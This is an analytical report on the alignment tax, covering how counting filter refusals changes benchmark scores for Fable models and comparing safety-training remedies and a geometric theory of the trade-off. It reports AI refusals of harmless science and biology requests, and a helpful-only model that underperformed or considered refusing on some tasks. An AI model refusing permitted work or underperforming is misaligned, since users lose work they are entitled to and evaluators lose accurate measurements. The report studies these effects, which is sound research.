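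| Model | Test | Fallback answers counted | Counted as failures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Vals Index (a composite) | 75.14 | 74.92 | 0.22 |
| | GPQA Diamond (science) | 93.18 | 55.56 | 37.62 |
| Fable 5.1 | Vals Index | 67.87 | 66.85 | 1.02 |
| | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 85.02 | 79.03 | 5.99 |
| | Legal Research Bench | 55.29 | 54.33 | 0.96 |
| | SRE Bench (running online services) | 22.90 | 10.69 | 12.21 |

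Under the stricter rule, Fable 5 fell from second to 94th place on GPQA. Its result on the Vals Index, a composite benchmark, barely changed because few of the index's tasks involve the flagged subjects, so a reader who checked only the index would have missed the drop on GPQA.

The evaluators of Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, had to search separate log entries to tell the two models' work apart, because the answers did not show which model had produced them. The Batch article gives a pass rate of 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 completed by itself, 17.6% for those diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall, compared with 24.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The three Claude figures imply that diverted tasks made up about 15% of the total, so the refusal rate of about 35% that the evaluators also reported presumably counts something else.

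The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, did not run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it did not want to expose its private questions. Anthropic had started keeping all prompts sent to the model for 30 days.

### What each scoring rule adds or removes

If the filters flag a share p of the tasks, and the fallback model gets a share b of those right, then

$$\text{score with fallback}-\text{score with refusals as failures}=p\,b$$

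With p at 0.08 and b at 0.6, the two scores differ by 4.8 points. Artificial Analysis put Fable 5 about 5 points ahead of the best model from any other company, so the choice of rule could account for nearly all of that lead. This is only an illustration, because it gives every task equal weight, unlike the real index, and nobody has published b for that index.

Both numbers can be roughly estimated for GPQA. Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, scored 94.1% in Anthropic's tests. If Fable 5 was equally accurate on the questions it answered itself, the filters must have flagged about 41% of the test, and Opus 4.8 must have answered about 92% of the flagged questions correctly. Vals AI's *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) appears to report a similar score for that model, 92.4% on the whole test. On this estimate, the filters lower the GPQA score by about 1 point for a user with the fallback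 and about 38 points for a user without it.

A user with the fallback loses only the difference between the two models on the flagged tasks. If the main model would have got a share a of those tasks right, the loss is p(a − b). On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Anthropic measured 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 84.3% for Fable 5, with 20.9% of attempts falling back. The formula implies a gap of almost 18 points between the two models on the flagged attempts, although Opus 4.8 was only about 5 points behind Mythos 5 on the whole test. Mythos 5 may be unusually strong on the flagged tasks, or switching models mid-task may have lowered the score. Chance could also explain part of the gap, because the test has only 89 different tasks.

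A tester can also leave refused tasks out of the score. Tessl, a software company, compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on 917 tasks that both models completed. Fable 5 scored 92.9 and Opus 4.8 scored 92.0. Tessl had excluded 26 tasks that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 finished. If those tasks count as zeros for Fable 5, its score falls to 90.3, and Opus 4.8 takes the lead if it averaged more than about 32 on them.

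SRE Bench shows how much a score can depend on the rule for counting refusals. Fable 5.1 needed the fallback on 195 of 262 tasks, and its score drops from 22.9% to 10.7% if all of those count as failures. It passed about 42% of the 67 tasks that it finished without help. None of these three scores is obviously a measure of the model's capability, because the 67 tasks may have been easier than the rest, and Fable 5.1 may have done much of the work on some of the 195 before a filter stepped in.

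Even the refusal rate depends on the harness, the program that passes tasks and tools to a model. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, tested Fable 5.1 on its own biology benchmarks with two harnesses, Pi and Anthropic's Claude Code. On one benchmark, the model refused 49.3% of the time with Pi and 16.8% with Claude Code. Claude Opus 5 refused more often with Claude Code than with Pi on most of the benchmarks.

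Developers can also adjust filters after release. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back after temporarily withdrawing it, Mercor, which runs tests of professional work, found that the model's score for debugging live software had dropped from 69.7% to 50.3%. Mercor attributed the drop to added safeguards. The model's score on another type of software task fell by only 2 points, and its score on a separate test of office work hardly changed.

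Artificial Analysis reported that the fallback produced about 4% of the output tokens for Fable 5.1. This figure is not directly comparable to the earlier rate of 8%, which counted tasks. A short science question uses fewer tokens than a long programming task, so the share of tasks could be well above 4%.

### Arguments for and against counting refusals as failures

The argument for counting refusals is that a benchmark should measure what users will get. A chemist whose question is refused can't use the answer, even if the model's weights contain it. The Batch article argues that a score taken without the filters applies to a version of Fable 5 that the public cannot use, and that evaluators should report what developers can count on in practice. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a later article on Claude Opus 5, reports that users' complaints about Fable 5 included its refusals of harmless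 science questions.

Opponents argue that a correct refusal is what the developer intended. If refusals count as failures on dangerous subjects, a model that helps anyone plan a cyberattack will outrank one that declines, and developers will have a reason to weaken their safeguards. Anthropic adds that the same request can be useful from a security professional and dangerous from an attacker. ProgramBench, for example, tests whether a model can rebuild a program from its compiled form. The cybersecurity filters block that kind of work, so Anthropic published no separate ProgramBench result for Fable 5.

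The argument against counting refusals as lost capability is strong for harmful requests, but capability benchmarks contain few of them. An organic chemistry exam question has a known answer that would give an attacker little help. Anthropic could fairly reply that a filter has access only to the request and can't distinguish an exam from the early stages of a weapons project. Even so, the user gets no answer, and a score that describes the public service can reasonably include that loss. Harmful requests belong in a separate safety test, where a refusal counts as a success.

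None of this bears on whether safety training damaged the model, because the filters didn't change Fable 5's weights. To find that out, a tester has to remove the filters and measure what the model can do when it isn't refusing. Developers often use a helpful-only version for this, as Anthropic did in many of its tests of dangerous biological knowledge. But Anthropic noticed that even this version considered refusing or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks, so a helpful-only score can still be a little too low.

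### Safe partial answers

A model can sometimes avoid both refusing and fully complying by giving only the safe part of an answer. If someone asks how to make a toxic gas from cleaning products, the model could list the products that people should never mix and explain what to do after an accident, but leave out the quantities and method. A worried parent would get most of what they needed from this reply.

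Ma and colleagues trained models with a "safe redirect" option, which is a version of this idea. A separate classifier judged the last reply in each training conversation. In harmful conversations, the model received the full reward for either refusing or redirecting without harmful content. In harmless ones, it received the reward only for helping.

The extra option had mixed effects. With it, Qwen refused 43% of the harmless XSB requests instead of 57%, but gave safe replies to 88% of attacks instead of 93%. Llama became slightly safer and refused a little less on XSB, but scored lower on MT-Bench, at 5.21 instead of 5.86.

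It isn't clear that the redirect option caused these differences, because the reward changed too. The comply-or-refuse models were rewarded, without a classifier, when their stated decision matched the conversation's known status as harmful or harmless. Ma and colleagues could not use that simpler reward with three options, because refusing and redirecting are both acceptable replies to a harmful request.

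The training also did not encourage useful redirects, because it rewarded empty and helpful ones equally. A better experiment would train two copies of a model on the same requests with the same kind of reward, allow only one copy to give partial answers, and have judges rate every reply for harm and usefulness. Multiple-choice tests cannot show the benefit of partial answers, because they score a partial answer no higher than a refusal.

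## Whether the trade-off is inherent or depends on the training method

If safety always reduced capability by a fixed amount, two methods that made a model equally safe would lower its scores equally. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found large differences between methods. They trained four chat models on harmful requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. GPT-4o wrote a safe reply and a harmful one to each request. SFT used only the safe replies, and DPO used both.

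The table gives average accuracy on MMMLU, a translation of MMLU that covers 15 languages including English, and on the multilingual arithmetic test MGSM.

| Starting model | MMMLU before | After SFT | After DPO | MGSM before | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.26 | 50.55 | 58.04 | 63.89 | 52.95 | 62.91 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.65 | 59.22 | 65.15 | 64.87 | 73.42 | 65.35 |
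| Llama-2-7B | 32.05 | 24.00 | 31.86 | 10.95 | 6.22 | 11.04 |
| Llama-3-8B | 48.17 | 17.65 | 41.53 | 56.04 | 20.84 | 53.13 |

Qwen2.5-7B lost almost 8 points on MMMLU after SFT and 0.2 after DPO. Llama-3-8B gives the best comparison because the two methods made it about equally safe on MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in ten languages. Its rate of failed replies there fell from 21.2% to 8.5% after SFT and 8.4% after DPO, though SFT did somewhat better on a second safety test, with 5.2% failures against 8.6%. SFT lowered the model's MMMLU score by 30 points, to 17.65, while DPO lowered it by fewer than 7. Guessing would earn about 25%, so the SFT model must often have failed to give a usable answer, and the 30 points can't all be lost knowledge.

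Qin and colleagues' own method did better than both. It uses two copies of the same model. The "teacher" copy sees a harmful request in a language such as Bengali, together with the English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. The "student" copy sees only the Bengali request. The student writes a reply, and training moves its next-token probabilities toward the teacher's. After this training, Llama-3-8B failed on only 2.0% of the MultiJail prompts, and its MMMLU score was almost unchanged at 48.16. When the researchers gave the teacher a ready-made refusal instead of the English hints, the failure rate was 11.6% and MMMLU fell to 18.58. The safer version also kept more capability, which would not happen if each gain in safety required a fixed loss of capability.

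### A side-by-side comparison of remedies

Researchers have proposed several ways to protect capability during safety training. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four of them on the same data. They took 10,000 harmful prompts from the public dataset PKU-SafeRLHF and had GPT-4o-mini write refusals. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with SFT, with DPO, and with SFT followed by DPO.

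The table covers SFT followed by DPO. The safety score is the unweighted mean of four tests that use harmful or offensive requests. The capability score is the mean of six other tests, including MMLU, GPQA, IFEval and SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions. Both means are calculated from the published results.

| Version | Qwen safety | Qwen capability | Llama safety | Llama capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
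| Starting model | 55.8 | 56.9 | 62.7 | 49.3 |
| Safety training alone | 88.4 | 51.8 | 79.7 | 43.1 |
| With weight averaging | 77.6 | 54.5 | 72.7 | 48.2 |
| With low-rank training | 89.2 | 42.9 | 80.1 | 32.8 |
| With general data mixed in | 73.7 | 54.1 | 69.2 | 48.0 |
| With gradient projection | 87.8 | 55.0 | 80.0 | 47.9 |

Mixing in 10,000 examples of ordinary helpful conversation recovered a good part of the capability but erased almost half of Qwen's safety gain and more than half of Llama's. None of the four safety tests measures refusals of harmless requests, so some of the safety scores may come from models that refuse too much.

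DPO did not reliably preserve more capability than SFT here. Used alone, DPO lowered Llama's capability score by 9 points, while SFT lowered it by 2.3. The loss depends on the combination of model, data and settings, and nobody has yet found a method that minimizes it in every case.

### Averaging the weights from before and after

Lin and colleagues found that weight averaging gave the best compromise among the remedies they tried in 2023. The developer finishes alignment training and then blends each weight with its earlier value:

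$$\theta_{\text{blend}}=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{before}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

Setting λ to 0 gives the starting model, and setting it to 1 gives the aligned model. A developer can try many values of λ without retraining. Lin and colleagues also tested using different values of λ for different layers of the network, which improved the trade-off further.

In the newer comparison, averaging removed about half of Qwen's capability loss and kept about two thirds of its safety gain. On Llama, it removed more than 80% of the loss and kept about 60% of the gain. Averaging takes little compute and is fairly dependable, but it undoes some of the safety training.

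### Projecting safety updates away from other skills

Gradient projection is meant to remove only the part of each safety update that lowers capability. In the earlier example of a model with two weights, the reasoning gradient was (1, 0) and the safety gradient was (−0.5, 1). Training on safety lowered reasoning because the first components had opposite signs. Projection subtracts the part of the safety gradient that lies along the reasoning gradient, which leaves (0, 1). To a first approximation, a step based on (0, 1) leaves reasoning unchanged and still improves safety, but by 20% less than the full step would.

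With several skills to protect, the developer collects their gradients, constructs perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space, and stores these as the columns of a matrix U. The projected safety gradient is

$$\tilde g_{\text{safe}}=g_{\text{safe}}-U\,U^{\top}g_{\text{safe}}$$

Sun, Zhang and colleagues used only two reference gradients, one computed from 200 examples of helpful conversation and the other from 200 factual questions. They recomputed both every 30 steps during SFT and every 5 steps during DPO, because the gradients change as the weights move. With DPO on Qwen, the SimpleQA score was 3.33 before training and 3.35 after training with regular updates. Without updates, it fell to 1.50, no better than with unprotected DPO.

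Projection kept 98% of Qwen's safety gain and removed over 60% of its capability loss. On Llama, it kept all of the safety gain and removed more than three quarters of the capability loss. Plain SFT took 1 hour 49 minutes, SFT with projection took 2 hours 56 minutes, and SFT with general data mixed in took just over 4 hours.

The paper's headline figure, the average of each test's percentage change from the starting model, is less informative than these results. Projection raised Qwen's average gain from 34.0% to 42.7%, but about 7.5 points of that improvement come from SimpleQA. Qwen initially answered only 3.3% of SimpleQA questions correctly, so a fall to 0.5% counts as a loss of 84%. On Llama, SimpleQA accounts for more than the entire improvement. Sun, Zhang and colleagues advise readers to consult the individual scores, which show a more ordinary benefit, mainly better instruction following.

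*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to reinforcement learning. Suppose a layer of the network multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W. A change ΔW has no effect on the layer's output for that input if ΔW x = 0. The changes that satisfy this condition for all the inputs from a set of general tasks form a null space, and the method projects the safety updates into it. Using 40% of the human-labelled safety data in PKU-SafeRLHF, Niu and colleagues report better safety than existing methods without a loss of accuracy in mathematics, code or instruction following. They also prove that the method preserves the model's core capabilities while still improving safety, though a proof of this kind can cover only the capabilities that the chosen general tasks represent.

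### Low-rank safety training

In LoRA, the usual form of low-rank training, the change to a weight matrix W is the product of two thin matrices, B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B and A together contain 65,536, about 0.4% as many.

The argument for using LoRA in safety training is that refusal may require changing a model in only a few directions, which would rarely coincide with those used for other skills. Young (2026) estimates in *What Is the Alignment Tax?* that a random set of 8 directions out of 4,096 would overlap with an unrelated skill by about 0.2%, and notes that Mou and colleagues measured capability losses within 1% after LoRA safety training. Lee and colleagues also found small losses with Qwen3 models, which is consistent with this argument.

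LoRA limits the number of directions in which the weights can move, but not how far they move, and training doesn't choose those directions at random. In the comparison by Sun, Zhang and colleagues, LoRA followed by more LoRA performed worst by a wide margin. Qwen's IFEval score fell from 64.3 to 29.4 and Llama's from 67.3 to 16.8. Llama also scored 10.3% on GPQA, where guessing would earn 25%, so it must often have refused or answered in an unusable form.

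The learning rate may explain much of this. Sun, Zhang and colleagues used 0.0001 for LoRA and 0.000001 for training all the weights. LoRA normally needs a higher rate, but a developer who saw these results would probably lower it and try again. With DPO alone, LoRA roughly matched full training on Qwen and did better on Llama, with a capability score of 46.6 against 40.4. Low-rank training can therefore cause little loss of capability, though the low rank itself isn't the reason.

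### Choosing which preference pairs to use

A developer can also leave the algorithm alone and change the data. Kim and colleagues looked for preference pairs that do a lot of damage for little benefit. They score each pair on three features:

- The reference margin, which measures how strongly the starting model already favours one reply. It is the average log-probability per token of the preferred reply minus that of the rejected one. With averages of −1.0 and −1.5, for instance, the margin is 0.5.
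- The difference in length between the replies, because DPO can otherwise spend much of its effort on length.
- The similarity of vocabulary between the pair and a sample of general test questions.

A large positive margin means the model has little left to learn from the pair, and a large negative one means training has to reverse a strong preference. Kim and colleagues therefore favour pairs with margins near zero. They also favour pairs whose replies are similar in length and whose vocabulary differs from that of the general tests.

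For each feature, researchers divided a preference dataset into fifths by risk and trained a separate copy of Llama on each fifth. When they measured risk by reference margin, capability fell by 0.08 points after training on the lowest-risk fifth and by 3.48 points after training on the highest-risk fifth. When they used length, the losses were 0.38 and 2.19 points. Every copy saw the same number of pairs, so the differences came from the content of the data. Vocabulary had little effect on capability, but pairs that resembled the general tests taught the model less about human preferences.

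They then selected the best 5% of pairs, about 2,100 of 42,537, and compared them with a random 5%. The alignment gain in the table is the increase in how often the model gave the preferred reply the higher probability on pairs it had not seen.

| Harmlessness data | Llama capability loss | Llama alignment gain | Qwen capability loss | Qwen alignment gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 5.42 | 8.67 | 1.49 | 8.06 |
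| Random 5% | 1.08 | 7.00 | 0.70 | 3.46 |
| Selected 5% | 0.93 | 10.82 | 0.13 | 8.37 |

On Llama, using less data accounted for nearly all of the preserved capability, and careful selection mainly improved alignment. On Qwen, selection helped with both. Training on the selected pairs gave better alignment than training on the full set, with a small fraction of its 5.42-point capability loss, so most of that loss brought no gain in alignment. However, testing whether a model prefers the right reply in a pair is a weaker test than checking whether it refuses a harmful request, and Kim and colleagues did not measure refusals.

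They also ran something close to a matched control, using the same training on a similar number of pairs about helpfulness rather than harmlessness. Llama lost 5.35 points, almost exactly as much as it had lost from the harmlessness data. Qwen lost 2.31 points, compared with 1.49 from the harmlessness data. Helpfulness training lowered scores about as much as harmlessness training or more, so the loss probably comes from this style of preference training and has little to do with safety.

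### Which skills still lose, and what the tests can show

After training on all the harmlessness pairs, Llama lost 8.3 points on the arithmetic test GSM8K, 6.4 on IFEval and 5.5 on the coding test HumanEval, but only 3 to 4 on MMLU and ARC Challenge. After training on only the selected 5% of pairs, it lost at most 2 points on any test and only 0.3 on GSM8K.

Null-space projection also did worst on mathematics and code, according to Young, who says Niu and colleagues' losses were below 1% on most benchmarks, with exceptions in those two areas. Niu and colleagues' own summary is more favourable, listing mathematics and code among the tasks that kept their accuracy. Sun, Zhang and colleagues included neither in their ten main tests. In a separate check on Qwen, they found that GSM8K accuracy after SFT was 90.8% with projection and 89.6% without it, and after DPO was 91.2% with projection and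 90.7% without it. They did not give the starting model's score beside these, so the check shows a small benefit over unprotected training but not whether any loss remained.

A remedy looks better when researchers test it on the same skills they used to protect the model. Kim and colleagues tuned their method on held-out questions from the same five benchmarks they used for the final scores. This only slightly weakens their results, because using a random 5% of the data, which needed no such tuning, already avoided most of Llama's loss. The problem would be more serious if a developer relied on the method to protect translation, which none of the five benchmarks measures.

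The projection experiments give direct but mixed evidence on this point. When Sun, Zhang and colleagues protected only helpfulness during DPO, Qwen's SimpleQA score fell from 3.33 to 1.94. When they protected only truthfulness, it was 3.17. Protection seemed to extend only to related skills. But when they replaced both reference sets with 200 arithmetic problems in an SFT experiment, the score was 3.44, compared with 0.79 without projection, even though arithmetic problems contain none of the facts that SimpleQA tests. One possible explanation is that the unprotected model had learned to decline factual questions, and that any reference data containing real answers discourages this. If so, projection partly protects the model's tendency to answer.

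### Safety and capability as directions

All these remedies lowered the alignment tax, but they don't establish how low it could go. Young offers a theory of the minimum. At any layer, a language model represents the text so far as a list of d numbers, or a point in d-dimensional space. Young assumes that safety corresponds to the direction of a unit vector v in this space, and each capability to that of another unit vector c, along which the score on that task rises fastest.

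Alignment moves the point by some vector δ. The KL penalty limits how far it can move, which Young simplifies to a maximum length B. The changes in safety and capability are the inner products

$$\Delta_S=\langle v,\delta\rangle,\qquad \Delta_C=\langle c,\delta\rangle$$

If α is the angle between v and c, the largest possible safety gain for a given change in capability is

$$\Delta_S=\Delta_C\cos\alpha+\sin\alpha\sqrt{B^2-\Delta_C^2}$$

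Young defines the tax rate τ as the squared length of the part of v that lies within the space spanned by the capability directions. With one capability, τ is simply cos²α. The safety gain available with no change in capability is then

$$\Delta_S^{\text{free}}=B\sqrt{1-\tau}$$

If α is 60°, then cos α is 0.5 and the tax rate τ is 0.25. The safety gain possible without reducing capability is B√0.75, or about 87% of the largest possible gain, B. A tax rate of 25% therefore lowers this gain by only about 13%, because the gain is proportional to the square root of 1 − τ.

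The geometry also explains why projection might work better than averaging. Suppose α is 120°, so that safety and capability partly conflict. Moving along v gives the full safety gain, B, and lowers capability by 0.5B. If the representation shifts in proportion to the weights, averaging the result equally with the starting model halves both figures, to a safety gain of 0.5B and a capability loss of 0.25B. An ideal projection would give a safety gain of 0.87B with no capability loss.

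### The tax rate can't distinguish a cost from a gain

The two examples show that the definition of τ is flawed because it doesn't distinguish a tax on capability from a bonus. Angles of 60° and 120° both give a τ of 0.25, because squaring removes the minus sign. Yet the last 13% of safety raises capability by 0.5B at 60° and lowers it by the same amount at 120°.

The problem is clearest at α = 0, where the safety and capability directions are identical. The frontier formula becomes Δ_S = Δ_C, so every gain in safety brings an equal gain in capability. Young nevertheless calls this a "linear and unavoidable" trade-off and says that any safety gain requires capability loss when τ is 1. That description fits an angle of 180°, where the formula gives Δ_S = −Δ_C.

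The second version of Young's paper keeps both descriptions. It also contains a result that Young calls a negative tax, in which an improvement in capability adds to safety if it points partly in the safety direction. This is the right idea, and the first version had it too, but the definition of τ still ignores the sign. Reporting the inner product of v and c itself would be a simple fix, because it is positive when safety training should help a skill and negative when it should harm it.

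The same omission affects gradient projection, which removes a safety step's effect on reasoning whether that effect is harmful or helpful. If the safety gradient in the two-weight example had been (0.5, 1), a safety step would have improved reasoning, and projection would have removed that improvement.

Young also concludes that when two safety goals push a capability in opposite directions, holding the capability fixed makes the goals easier to achieve together. This conclusion depends on rescaling each goal by how much of it remains achievable once the capability is fixed. Without that rescaling, an extra constraint can never increase the largest gain available. For example, if the two goals are perpendicular and have inner products of 0.5 and −0.5 with the capability, the best equal gain is 0.71B with or without the constraint, so protecting the capability neither reduces nor adds to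 safety.

### The part that shrinks with model size

Young's most useful proposal is to divide the tax rate into two parts:

$$\tau=\tau_0+R(d)$$

The first part, τ₀, comes from overlap between tasks. Chemistry knowledge helps with both coursework and dangerous synthesis, and the skills used in persuasive writing also help with manipulation. A larger model would have the same overlap.

The second part, R(d), comes from crowding. A model has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so even unrelated features overlap a little. Two random directions in d dimensions have an average squared inner product of 1/d, so if safety overlaps with m capabilities only by chance, R(d) is about m/d. With 100 such capabilities, R(d) is about 0.1 in a model with 1,000 dimensions and 0.01 in one with 10,000. If τ₀ were 0.25, the free share of safety would rise from about 81% in the smaller model to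 86% in the larger one, and it would stay below 87% however many dimensions were added.

Crowding goes away in larger models only if the number of capabilities, m, grows more slowly than the dimension, d. Young points out that if the two grow in proportion, a larger model has the same accidental tax as a small one. Since larger models acquire new abilities, developers can't assume that the tax will shrink.

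All of this depends on the strong assumption that safety and capabilities behave like straight directions. The theory is accurate only for small changes near the starting model, because the directions may turn as training continues. The prediction about size also assumes that the model packs unrelated features at random. The theory describes average behaviour, so it doesn't cover attackers who search for the worst case. Young argues that the success of linear methods such as averaging suggests the approximation holds fairly far from the starting point. But the 31-point loss after ten minutes of training in *Safety Tax* looks like a large change.

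Young fits several earlier findings into the theory, including the results on averaging, LoRA and null-space projection, but does not offer them as evidence. Any theory with a parameter that varies continuously from full conflict to no conflict would fit them equally well. For instance, Young attributes the large losses in reasoning to mechanisms that reasoning shares with the decision to comply, but nobody measured that overlap before the training.

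### Measurements that would decide the question

The theory makes testable predictions. Before any safety training, researchers could estimate the safety direction and a direction for each task from the model's internal representations, then rank the tasks by how much performance the theory predicts each will lose. The actual losses after training should follow roughly the same order. The ranking has to use signed overlaps between the safety and task directions, or it will predict losses for tasks that should improve.

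The second test needs a family of models of increasing size. Young predicts that as the models grow, losses in arithmetic and translation will shrink, while losses in chemistry and persuasive writing will level off above zero. Existing evidence on translation is discouraging, since the largest InstructGPT model lost more than twice as much as a much smaller one, though InstructGPT was trained mostly for helpfulness.

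Sun, Zhang and colleagues provide a small amount of newer data from three sizes of Qwen2.5, which they trained on the same prompts without any protection. The table shows each model's loss on IFEval and its gain on StrongReject, which here measures resistance to two kinds of jailbreak.

| Model size | Method | StrongReject gain | IFEval loss | IFEval points lost per 10 gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
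| 0.5 billion | SFT | 48.1 | 5.4 | 1.1 |
| 3 billion | SFT | 26.1 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| 7 billion | SFT | 45.7 | 7.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 billion | DPO | 36.3 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| 3 billion | DPO | 16.7 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 7 billion | DPO | 18.8 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

Safety training with DPO lowered IFEval scores less in larger models, while safety training with SFT lowered them more. IFEval has only about 540 prompts, so each drop has a standard error of 2 to 3 points and neither trend is certain. Still, a researcher who tested only one method might have drawn the wrong conclusion about the effect of model size.

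A convincing experiment would train models of several sizes, each with several methods, including the best remedies for capability loss, and stop every run at the same level of safety. It would repeat each run with different random seeds, count refusals separately from wrong answers, and include a control with no safety content. For each task, it would then plot the smallest drop in score that any method achieved against model size. If that drop approaches zero, the trade-off on that task comes from the training method or from limited model capacity. A drop that stays above zero at every size would be good evidence of an inherent trade-off, though a better method could still overturn that conclusion.
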